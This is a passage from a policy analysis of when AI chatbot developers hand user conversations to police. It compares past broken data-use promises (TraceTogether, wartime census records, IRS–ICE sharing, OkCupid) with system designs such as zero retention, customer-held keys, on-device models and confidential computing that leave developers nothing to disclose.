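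These plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn someone. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) describes such a duty as uncertain under current law, although Altman has apologized for the company's failure to warn. American courts don't usually hold people responsible for failing to prevent someone else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), holding that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI was in a similar position, since its staff had read the conversations and considered calling the police. OpenAI could answer that it had never examined the user or agreed to treat her, and had no identified victim to warn.

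*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complained that the company had refused to give the conversations to the provincial government afterwards. If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI may not have been free to hand over the contents just because the province asked. The emergency exception might have allowed disclosure earlier, but it applies only while disclosure might avert a danger, and by then the danger had passed.

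### False alarms and chilled speech

The argument for more reporting is that a developer may be the only one to learn what a user is planning, and a needless police visit usually does far less harm than a school shooting. But a service of ChatGPT's size could cause a large number of needless visits.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 800 million users, 800 of whom are planning an attack. Its filter flags 720 of the planners and one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 80,000 harmless people. Reviewers then clear 99 percent of the harmless people and report 90 percent of the flagged planners. The police receive 648 reports on planners and about 800 on harmless people.

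Suppose the company now lowers its threshold, so that reviewers report 95 percent of the planners but also 5 percent of the harmless users. The police hear about 36 more planners and 3,200 more innocent people, or about 89 more false reports for each additional real one. The lower threshold could still be worthwhile if the police respond gently and prevent even a few attacks. It looks much worse if officers arrive armed at the homes of people in a mental health crisis, or are too busy with false reports to follow up the real ones.

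Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). According to CKOM, she thinks a legal standard might not differ much from the policy OpenAI says it already had. On that view, legislation would make companies' standards more uniform but might not have led to a referral in June 2025.

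Referrals could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before telling anyone else, and the chatbot can suggest a crisis line. If such people expect to be reported to the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, and the developer will lose the chance to help or report them. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

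It's also uncertain whether a referral would have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attack. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter. They had made several mental health calls to her home and seized guns from it, and the guns' lawful owner had petitioned to get them back. A report from OpenAI might have changed how officials handled the guns, or they might have just added it to an already long file. But the police could have judged the report's importance better than OpenAI, because they knew about the guns and the company had only the chats. This is a good argument for reporting borderline cases to a trained police unit, provided that the unit has options short of arrest.

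### Would the law make referrals compulsory?

House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which the government introduced in June, would set up a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when large chatbot services "should" notify the RCMP that a user may kill or seriously injure someone. The guidelines alone would not oblige companies to report anyone.

Other parts of the bill are binding. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to end the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. Developers would also have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, if they have any, and how many notifications they made. This would add to what OpenAI now publishes, which is a total without a breakdown. The public version would leave out the circumstances of each report.

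The bill says that nothing in it requires companies to search proactively for harmful content. But it does require them to adopt the measures that later regulations prescribe for users who express violent intentions, which could conceivably include notifying the police. An Epoch Times essay critical of the bill argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push companies to monitor and report more anyway. That seems likely, since a company worried about penalties may treat recommendations as requirements.

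The tests differ mostly in how soon the harm must be expected and how much evidence a developer needs.

| Test | Harm | How soon | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Violence | Imminent | Credible planning |
| OpenAI, by February 2026 | Violence | Imminent | A potential risk, even without a stated target, means or time |
| US emergency exception | Death or serious physical injury | Soon enough to require disclosure without delay | A good-faith belief |
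| Anthropic's privacy policy of September 2026 | Serious harm to a person or property | No limit | A good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary |
| Guidelines under Bill C-34 | Death or serious bodily harm to another person | No limit | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk |

The Canadian test could conflict with American law. A developer might have reasonable grounds to suspect that a user will attack someone next year, and so "should" notify the RCMP. But it would struggle to call this an emergency that requires disclosure without delay under the US emergency exception. Anthropic's policy has a similar problem with threats to property, which the exception doesn't cover. To report those, the company would need another exception, such as the user's consent.

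The bill isn't law yet, and a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses at the start of December (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). British Columbia wanted the bill to go further (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The federal government's statement on the bill lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill affects (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026).

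No US state appears to require chatbot developers to report violent users to the police. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2026) describes a 2025 California law that makes companies adopt protocols for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and a bill, the PAUSE Act, that would also cover users who intend to harm others. The duties described in the analysis concern how the chatbot responds, starting with a warning to the user.

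### What remains of "valid legal process"

Anthropic's promise to require valid legal process, like OpenAI's warrant promise, covers only responses to government requests. Anthropic would therefore have kept its promise even if everything in the Florida arrest report is true.

A referral can give the police probable cause for a warrant covering the rest of the account, as well as the user's phone and home. A judge decides whether to issue the warrant, but by then the police have already read the messages that the developer picked out. The developer's reviewer decided to disclose those messages under a test that the company can change without telling users.

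Companies have more reason to loosen that test than to tighten it. OpenAI faces several lawsuits for not reporting users, while a developer that reports a harmless user in good faith has little to fear in court. After an attack, public anger also pushes companies to report more, and the people harmed by false alarms seldom make the news. A promise to demand a warrant does nothing to reduce this pressure, because a government that wants to see more conversations can ask developers to report more of them.

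Developers could separately promise to publish the exact test they use to decide when to report a user to the police, announce changes to it before applying them, and tell reported users once any danger has passed. OpenAI has promised Canada more "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but O'Leary's letter doesn't commit the company to any of these steps.

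## Data collected for one purpose and used for another

Repurposing means using data for a purpose other than the one an organization collected it for. When OpenAI loosened its test for reporting users to the police, it changed what could happen to chats that people had written for other reasons. Promises about how data will be used have failed because officials overlooked an existing law, a government made a new law or agreement, a company rewrote its terms, or a company secretly gave the data away.

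### The law a minister forgot

In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which other users a person had been near, so that health officials could trace Covid-19 infections. On June 5, the minister in charge assured Parliament, "This data is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*). The phone stored the data in encrypted form and erased it after 25 days. The health ministry would see it only if the user tested positive.

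But under section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, the police can order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. According to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, a member of the public asked Balakrishnan in late October 2020 whether he was certain that the police couldn't use the data in a murder case. His staff checked and told him that the code applied, and that the police had already asked for TraceTogether data once.

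Balakrishnan then spent weeks discussing with Cabinet colleagues whether to exempt the data. The public learned of the problem on January 4, 2021, when another minister, Tan, answered a question that a member of Parliament had filed in December (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). A day later, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), Balakrishnan admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition member pointed out that several ministers had given the same assurance and asked why nobody in government had corrected them for months.

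The police gained very little from the data. According to Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, they had asked for it only in connection with a murder in May 2020, and the suspect hadn't installed the app. Even if the suspect had installed it, the phone would have held at most 25 days of encounters and no locations, so the app's design limited the police more than the minister's assurance did.

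In February 2021 Parliament replaced the assurance with a law. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from MDDI, the ministry now responsible for digital policy, explains that officials could use the data only to trace contacts and investigate seven categories of serious offense, such as terrorism, kidnapping and rape. These limits overrode every other law. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, and the government had to delete the data once the pandemic ended.

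The government largely kept this second promise. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government had deleted all the data by February 1, 2024, except for the data on the May 2020 murder, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone later challenges the conviction or sentence. This exception is broader than the one Balakrishnan described to Parliament in 2021, when he said data used in an investigation would be deleted once the court proceedings were over.

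The government lost few users after its assurance failed. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked it to delete their data, while 390,000 joined. By the end of April 2021, 1,155 of 4.9 million people had asked to leave, according to *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)* (Balakrishnan, 2021). The rest may have stayed despite objecting, because the country was in a pandemic and the government was preparing to require the app or a matching token for entry to many public places.

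Balakrishnan also said that Parliament wouldn't have needed the debate if he had added "subject to prevailing legislation" to his original assurance. AI developers' privacy policies already contain such a clause, so they are unlikely to fail in exactly this way. The clause spares the developer embarrassment, but it doesn't keep the police from getting a user's data. A Singaporean who had read "subject to prevailing legislation" would still have needed to know about section 20 to understand what the clause allowed.

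### Census answers in wartime

Before the 1910 US census, President William Howard Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with taxation or army service, and that nobody could "be harmed in any way by furnishing the information required". *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) describes how officials argued during the First World War that the proclamation didn't have the force of law, and used people's 1910 answers to investigate and prosecute those who hadn't registered for the draft. Congress didn't give individuals' answers legal protection until 1929.

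Ten years later, the FBI proposed giving intelligence agencies access to census answers. The Census Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, organized opposition, and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed not to send a bill to Congress. In early 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, revived the proposal within days of his confirmation, and after Pearl Harbor he suggested adding it to a larger war bill.

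It became part of U.S. Congress' *Second War Powers Act* (1942). The secretary of commerce could now give census records to any agency that wanted them "in connection with the conduct of the war", regardless of other laws. This covered records "now or hereafter in the possession of the Department of Commerce", so people who had already answered the 1940 census under the 1929 guarantee lost their protection.

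In August 1943, while investigating reported threats against Roosevelt, the Secret Service asked the Census Bureau for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). It received the list in seven days, according to Fordham Now. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* quotes the bureau as later saying it had "no evidence" of having released identifiable information during the war.

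Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found the evidence, which became public in 2007. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the bureau had no records of the handover, so they searched the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data* reports that the bureau had already apologized in 2000 for giving the military neighborhood-level figures that helped it remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Anderson and Seltzer concluded that the 1943 disclosure was legal.

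The wartime provision lapsed in 1947. Other uses of it probably remain undiscovered because the surviving records are incomplete. Stuart Rice, who supervised federal statistics, listed at least 31 requests from three agencies for confidential statistical information in the first 96 days after Roosevelt issued the rules.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Immigrants without legal status often file US tax returns, which give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their home addresses. Section 6103 of the tax code requires the IRS to keep this information confidential, with listed exceptions, including one for investigations of crimes unrelated to tax. On April 7, 2025, the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed an agreement to share information under that exception. The Economic Policy Institute reports that the agreement became public through a court declaration. Bloomberg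 Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026) reports that several IRS officials quit over it.

That summer ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains how the IRS chose them. The law requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, which prevents it from simply using the IRS to find people. But in about 90 percent of the disclosures, the IRS matched only the name and taxpayer number. ICE had to fill in something that looked like a zip code, but the IRS didn't check the rest of the address, which ICE sometimes entered as "Unknown Address".

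The law also limits disclosure to officers "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation. One ICE employee received all of the roughly 47,000 responses.

The courts reached different results because they considered different questions. In February 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found that the agreement itself was probably lawful, because the statute lets the IRS disclose an address in response to a complete request. In a separate case, the trial judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly examined what the IRS had done. In November 2025, she blocked further disclosures unless they strictly complied with the statute, and she later found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", as CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* reports. The appeals court upheld her block on September 8, 2026, and, according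 to FedScoop, warned that officials face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for willful violations.

A judge in Massachusetts went further and barred ICE from using the addresses it had already received. The government appealed, and at a hearing in October 2026 the appeals judges suggested that its reading of the exception could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

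The tax code protected people late and incompletely, but it gave the judges specific requirements to enforce. They could check ICE's request against those requirements and see that an address was missing. A developer's promise to disclose data only under "valid legal process" would give a judge much less to enforce.

### When the company rewrites its terms

AI developers can change their own promises without Congress. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would let consumers choose whether it could train models on their chats, and would keep the data for five years if they allowed it. Those who refused would stay on the 30-day retention period, the default Anthropic had set in an earlier update. It also promised not to use deleted conversations for future training.

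Wheeler (2025) compared Anthropic's old and new privacy policies in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to such policies. Under the old policy, Anthropic generally trained on chats only if the user had switched training on. Under the new one, it may do so unless the user switches training off. Anthropic's announcement accurately emphasized that users have a choice, but the default, which Wheeler accurately emphasized, matters more for users who click through notices without reading them.

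Meta (2025) announced on October 1 that it would use people's interactions with its AI features, which have more than a billion monthly users, to personalize posts and ads starting December 16. It began notifying users on October 7. Someone who discusses hiking with Meta AI might see ads for hiking gear. Meta said it would exclude sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views, according to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*.

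Meta doesn't seem to have previously promised to keep AI chats out of advertising, so it may not have broken a commitment. Users could still have assumed that a private conversation wouldn't affect the ads they see. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), signed by 36 organizations, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate and suspend the practice.

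Neither company mentioned the police as a reason for its change. But a company's commercial decisions can greatly increase what a government can get, even if the government's legal powers stay the same.

Suppose a user has ten conversations a week with a chatbot and deletes each one when it ends. If the developer erases deleted chats after 30 days, it holds about 43 of them at any time. If it keeps copies for five years, it eventually holds about 2,600. The police need the same warrant in both cases, but with five-year retention it could yield about 60 times as many conversations, including some from years before anyone suspected the user.

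Anthropic's change had a smaller effect than this. Anthropic no longer uses a chat for future training once the user deletes it, and its help pages now describe the long-lived training copies as de-identified. A warrant for a named account might not reach a copy that Anthropic can't connect to the account. The change's protection against the police therefore depends on whether Anthropic can reverse the de-identification, which its announcement didn't make clear.

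Repurposing can also create new records. To show relevant ads, a company has to infer each user's interests, and it may store them as labels on the account. A label such as "looking for a divorce lawyer" is easy to search for across a billion accounts. A prosecutor might argue that the label is non-content data, available without a warrant. The company could answer that it reveals the substance of a conversation. The company's argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided the question for chatbots.

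Advertising also weakens the legal case for protecting the chats themselves. Prosecutors can already argue that a developer uses chats for its own business when it trains models on them, and mining chats for ads is a clearer example of such use.

### The OkCupid photographs

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, filed in March 2026, alleges that the dating site OkCupid broke a promise in its privacy policy, which it had not changed. In 2014 the policy told users that the company would share their personal information only with service providers, business partners and related companies, to meet legal obligations, or after giving them a chance to refuse.

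In September 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, an AI company that develops facial recognition, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for photographs. He wrote that the site must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data", according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai had no business relationship with OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million photos, along with users' locations and demographic details, without payment, a contract or any limits on how Clarifai could use the data.

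The New York Times reported the transfer in 2019. The FTC alleges that executives then prepared a misleading statement for the newspaper, and that OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was "false". The FTC had to go to court to make the company hand over documents for its investigation.

OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas settled in March 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer. The settlement bars them from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal data. They paid no fine, because the FTC can't impose one for a first violation of this kind. Clarifai, which the FTC didn't accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, which it could have used for years by then.

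The case matters for government access even though the photos went to a private company. Clarifai had made no promise to OkCupid's users, and it has worked for the US military. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the military got the photos. But if an AI developer gave users' conversations to another company in the same way, a government could demand them from a company the users had never heard of, or perhaps buy them. The developer could truthfully leave that demand or purchase out of its own transparency report.

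### Which changes were public

Users can react to a change only if they know about it, and the delay differed enormously.

| Change or use | Announced or hidden | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| Police access to TraceTogether data | Not disclosed at first; the minister says he overlooked it | Seven months after his assurance |
| Law allowing wartime use of census records | Public | When Congress passed it |
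| Secret Service's list of Japanese Americans | Hidden | 64 years after the handover |
| IRS–ICE agreement | Disclosed through a lawsuit | After the agencies had signed it |
| Anthropic's training and retention terms | Announced | About four weeks before they took effect |
| Meta's use of AI chats for ads | Announced | Eleven weeks before it took effect |
| OkCupid's transfer to Clarifai | Hidden, then denied | Five years after the transfer |

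An announcement helps most when the change applies only to future data. Meta's users could decide what to tell its chatbot after December 16. The 1942 law applied to answers Americans had already given in the 1940 census, and they couldn't take those back.

The public also learned about laws and agreements much sooner than about individual disclosures. Someone who had followed Congress closely in 1942 would have known that the government could obtain census answers, but not that the Secret Service had obtained some. Similarly, an AI user can learn from a revised privacy policy what the developer may do with chats, but not what it has done.

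### Promises that held

These examples can't show how often promises fail, because they come from a search for failures and kept promises rarely make news. But historians took six decades to confirm the census handover, so some promises that seem to have held may also have failed.

Anderson and Seltzer's history also includes cases in which the Census Bureau successfully refused to share data. In the early 1900s, the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the census director to show manufacturers' answers to the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated big companies. The director refused because the government had promised secrecy. The dispute reached the president's cabinet, which sided with the director. In 1930 the attorney general upheld the Census Bureau's power to refuse another agency a list of women in Rochester, New York, with their addresses and occupations.

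Congress later protected companies too. In a case involving the St. Regis Paper Company, the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the copies of census forms businesses kept in their own files were not confidential. Congress effectively overturned the ruling a year later.

A specific legal ban seems to have made the most difference. Taft's proclamation had no legal force and failed within a decade, while the 1930 refusal came a year after Congress had protected individuals' answers. Singapore is an even closer comparison, because the same government handled the same kind of data under both a minister's promise and a statute, and the statute worked better. In 2020, Australia passed a law that kept the police away from its contact-tracing app's data. When members of Singapore's Parliament raised the Australian approach, Tan replied that every country is different.

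A law protects people only until the legislature changes it. The 1929 census law was clear, but it didn't protect the Japanese Americans in Washington after Congress overrode it. Under Singapore's 25-day deletion rule, a new law couldn't have exposed older encounters, because the phones had already erased them.

Influence also helped. Manufacturers had lawyers and political allies, and the government needed them to answer its questions honestly. Japanese Americans in 1943 had little power to object, and many were in camps. Even so, wartime agencies obtained plenty of confidential business data, apparently without much protest from the companies.

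AI developers look more reliable than these agencies in some ways. The Census Bureau and the IRS belong to the same government as the agencies that wanted their data, and Roosevelt's administration could replace a census director who resisted. A president can't dismiss the head of Anthropic in the same way. The FBI also needs legal process or the company's cooperation to get a developer's chats, not just an agreement with another agency, and the company can object in court.

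But other features make a developer's promises less credible. A developer can rewrite its terms in a few weeks, it can profit from new uses of its data, and usually no statute forbids those uses as specifically as the tax code does. OkCupid's founders allegedly broke the company's promise because they had invested in a startup. People who run AI companies often invest in other companies too, and many of those companies would like to have users' conversations.

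An AI developer's business customers are like the manufacturers in some ways, because they have contracts and lawyers and spend enough that the developer wants to keep them. Anthropic's August 2025 change applied to consumer accounts and did not alter commercial customers' terms. But its June 2026 storage rule for its most capable models overrode even negotiated zero data retention agreements.

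## Systems that leave the developer nothing to hand over

Laws and contracts limit what a developer may do with the conversations it stores. A developer can also build its service so that it has no readable conversations to give anyone. Courts accept genuine inability to comply as a defense to contempt, so a judge can order such a company to search its records but can't punish it for finding nothing. If no copy of an old conversation exists, new owners and new privacy terms can't expose it either.

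### Signal and Proton

The messaging app Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them. On October 5, 2026, prosecutors in Washington, D.C., subpoenaed Signal for "all customer or subscriber account information" on four phone numbers. According to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), three of the numbers had no Signal account. For the fourth, Signal handed over the date and time the user created the account and the date it last connected to Signal's servers.

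Signal (2026) had published a similar subpoena in March, for 37 phone numbers. Signal gave account dates for only six. Seven had no account, and Signal had nothing on the other 24 for the period in question. Prosecutors still learned that 30 of the 37 numbers had Signal accounts, which could help an investigator work out how a group communicates.

Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight disclosures of this kind since 2016. After the first, The Washington Times (2016) quoted Brett Kaufman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who said Signal hadn't chosen to withhold its logs: "It's just that it couldn't." Signal's answers are fairly good evidence of what it stores, because lying to prosecutors would be a serious risk. But they don't show every demand Signal gets. For example, a gag order stopped it from mentioning the 37-number subpoena until the ACLU got the order loosened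 in late 2025.

Outsiders can check Signal's encryption more directly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published computer-checked proofs for the software that protects one-to-one chats, as *Machine-checked proofs* also reports. The proofs assume an attacker who controls the network and Signal's servers. They don't cover group chats or what the servers record about accounts. Users have to judge those records from Signal's statements and its answers to subpoenas.

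Proton, a Swiss company, offers a cleaner comparison because it runs two services under the same law. Its VPN keeps no record of who connected to which server. CyberInsider reports that in the first half of 2026 the VPN received 47 binding orders to identify who had used a particular server at a particular time. Proton refused all 47 for lack of data, as it had every earlier order since 2017. Its email service keeps more information about customers. According to Proton's *Transparency report*, the company complied with 5,971 of 6,378 orders in 2023, or 94 percent. Proton says it can't decrypt stored emails, so those orders presumably yielded account details. The difference in compliance comes mainly from what each service stores.

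Proton VPN can make its promise only because Swiss law, the company explains, doesn't require it to save connection logs. The security firm Securitum inspected Proton's Swiss systems over eight days in May 2026 and confirmed that there were none. The audit can't rule out logging that began afterwards, but Proton would then have had to deceive the Swiss authorities about every order it refused.

### How Google stopped answering geofence warrants

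Google's experience with geofence warrants shows how redesigning a system can add to the protection users get when a company fights warrants. In its Supreme Court brief in *Chatrie*, Google (2026) says it has objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants since 2022, and that in over 2,500 cases the police never replied. One warrant that Google defeated in court would have covered more than a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. These objections protected many people, but each one required Google to review the warrant and decide to fight it.

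In December 2023 Google announced that it would move users' location history from its servers to their phones. Police Magazine's *Google to No Longer Respond to Geofence Warrants* (2023) reports that a Google employee said the move was explicitly intended to end geofence warrants. EFF had been asking for such a change for years. Google completed the move in July 2025 and says it can no longer search the data or produce it for the police.

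Some investigators also stop asking a company for data once they know it has none. Google received 11,554 geofence warrants in 2020, while Apple, which didn't store the location data these warrants seek, received 13 in the first half of 2022, according to Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s*.

One drawback of the redesign is that it defeats narrow warrants for serious crimes along with overbroad ones. The police can still search a suspect's phone for the same data, but they can't use Google's database to identify the suspect. They may also turn to another company that tracks phones. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect customers' precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it keeps them.

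### Five designs for a chatbot

A chatbot developer can't simply copy Signal, which passes messages between people without needing to read them. A chatbot has to read a prompt to answer it, so the text is readable, at least briefly, inside the computer that runs the model. The designs below differ in who controls that computer and what data remains on it afterwards.

| Design | What the developer can still see | What an outsider can check | Which demand it defeats |
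|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Every chat until the deadline | The published deadline, but not the deletion | A warrant that arrives after the deadline |
| Zero data retention | Each prompt while the model answers it, and anything stored under an exception | The account's setting, but not the deletion | A warrant for past chats, unless an exception applies |
| Customer-held keys | Stored chats, as long as the customer leaves the key on | Each use of the key, roughly | A demand that arrives after the customer turns off the key |
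| A model on the user's device | Nothing, unless the app sends data back | What the device sends over the network | Any demand to the developer for chats |
| Confidential computing | When requests arrive and how large they are | Which software the server runs, if the hardware is sound | A warrant for past chats, and secret copying of new ones |

Short retention is the easiest to adopt. For the user who deletes ten chats a week, a 72-hour limit would leave about four of them on the company's servers at any time, instead of 43. A preservation request or court order can still stop the deletion, and the government can use a continuing intelligence directive to collect the chats as they come in.

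### Zero data retention and its exceptions

If the question about the tax letter had gone through a service with zero data retention, the developer would normally have neither the letter nor the answer to hand over when served with a warrant a week later. The arrangement also kept some of OpenAI's customers out of the 2025 preservation order.

But it's available only to some business customers, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists cases where their data is still stored. Anthropic may keep data when the law requires it, and may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. Anthropic explains on another help page that it also keeps the results of its safety filters. A record that a company's account triggered a weapons filter on a certain day reveals something about the conversation, even after the text is gone.

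Other exceptions depend on which features the customer uses. Anthropic keeps batch jobs (large sets of requests that it processes later) for 29 days, data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It doesn't block these features for customers with zero data retention. A programmer who adds one to a product can take that data outside the arrangement without seeing an error message, and their company's lawyers may never hear about it.

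Anthropic's most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5, return an error when an organization without data retention sends a request. The customer can turn on 30-day storage in one workspace and continue without retention in the others. That helps a law firm that needs the strongest model for only some of its work, but an employee who uses the wrong workspace creates a copy that the government can obtain with a warrant.

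Customers can check in their settings that zero retention is switched on, but they have to trust that it works because they can't inspect Anthropic's servers.

### Keys that the customer holds

Some business customers can instead have Anthropic store their conversations under a key they create at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic encrypts the conversations with data keys, and uses the customer's key to encrypt and decrypt those data keys. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says the customer can audit how Anthropic uses the key and remove its access. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* says Anthropic can't recover the data if the customer disables or deletes the key.

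Until then, Anthropic can read the conversations, because it has to decrypt them to continue a chat or search a file. A warrant served while the key is enabled can therefore still produce readable text. A gag order can stop Anthropic from telling the customer about the warrant, and a customer who knows about an investigation and destroys the key could face charges of obstructing justice. The design works best for a company that disables old keys on a fixed schedule, before anyone asks for the data.

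The customer's key leaves two gaps. Chats, files and sessions that predate it stay encrypted under Anthropic's own keys, according to Anthropic's technical guide. When Anthropic preserves content for a safety investigation, it re-encrypts it without using the customer's key, so turning off that key no longer protects the content.

The customer's cloud logs record when Anthropic used the key. They are useful evidence, but they don't capture every time a conversation is read, because Anthropic's systems keep unlocked keys in memory for short periods and can open several conversations in that time.

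### Models on the user's own device

When a model runs on the user's phone or laptop, the prompt doesn't have to leave the device. If it stays there, the developer has nothing to disclose and doesn't know that the user asked a question. A promise that prompts stay on the device is also the easiest to test, because a researcher can measure what the device sends over the network, as one did with the gigabytes that Grok Build was uploading.

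The police can still seize the device, and a cloud company may have a backup of the chat. But the police need to know whose device to seize. As with Google's location data, local storage therefore protects an unidentified user much better than someone the police already suspect.

The main drawback of running a model on one's own computer is that the model is weaker. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even when each parameter is compressed to four bits, and an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. The developers of the strongest models also don't let anyone download them. A business with its own servers can run larger open models, but the warrant then goes to that business.

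### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let a company run large models on its servers without being able to read the prompts. A special processor encrypts the data in memory and blocks the machine's administrator from reading it. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running, which the user's device can check before sending anything.

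Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, is the best-known example. Apple records a cryptographic fingerprint of each release of the server software in a public log that it can't alter without being noticed. When a user asks a question, the iPhone checks that the available servers are running software in the log, and encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it. The server answers and then erases the request. Apple left out the tools that would let its staff log in to a running server, and an outside company relays the traffic so that Apple doesn't see the user's network address.

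If prosecutors brought Apple a warrant for last week's requests, it should have none to produce. To start copying new requests, Apple would have to install different software, and iPhones would not send requests to servers running it unless Apple had added its fingerprint to the log. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can look for hidden functions, but it may take up to 90 days to do so after a version enters the log. A harmful version could therefore run for weeks before researchers could inspect it.

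Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, both announced in 2025, work on similar principles. So does Confer, a chatbot from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike.

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the hardware that many such services depend on. In each, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The equipment costs about $50 for Battering RAM and less than about $1,000 for each of the other two. WireTap and TEE.fail can extract the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key could make an ordinary server look like a protected one, and users' devices would send their prompts to it.

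Intel and AMD answered that their products aren't designed to stop attackers with physical access. That position is reasonable if the worry is a remote hacker, but it is much less reassuring here, because the operator owns the machines and a government might order it to open them up. The attacks don't carry over directly to Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's own chips. Apple also tries to limit the damage from a single compromised server by making it hard to route a particular user's requests to it.

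### Does a warrant appear in Anthropic's access log?

A developer that can read conversations can at least tell customers when it does. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that shows eligible business customers when an Anthropic employee has viewed their prompts or responses. Each entry identifies the message, the team and the reason, but not the employee, and can take two business days to arrive. The log covers Claude's API, and Claude Code when customers use it with an API key. It isn't available to consumers or to companies that use Claude through the Enterprise app, Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry.

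There are four possible reasons. Staff can view content for a safety or policy investigation, or because of an incident affecting the customer. Anthropic can preserve content for a policy investigation, or as evidence for a child safety report. None of these covers a subpoena, a warrant or a national security order, and Anthropic's description of the log doesn't mention legal process.

It's unclear what a customer would see in the access log if Anthropic handed the customer's conversations to the FBI. Anthropic says staff access content only for published reasons, and that an empty log means no human at the company has viewed it. Taken literally, this means an employee who opened a conversation to answer a warrant would have to leave an entry, although none of the published reasons fits. If software exported the conversation and nobody at Anthropic looked at it, there would be no entry, because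 the log leaves out automated processing. A gag order could also forbid an entry that would alert the customer.

Police preservation requests raise the same problem. Anthropic says it makes an entry when it preserves content, "regardless of how the preservation was initiated". That seems to include police requests, but neither of the two reasons for preservation covers them.

Anthropic is also testing a signed version of the log. Anthropic can add entries to it, but customers can check on their own computers whether any have been removed. This check can't detect an access that Anthropic never recorded.

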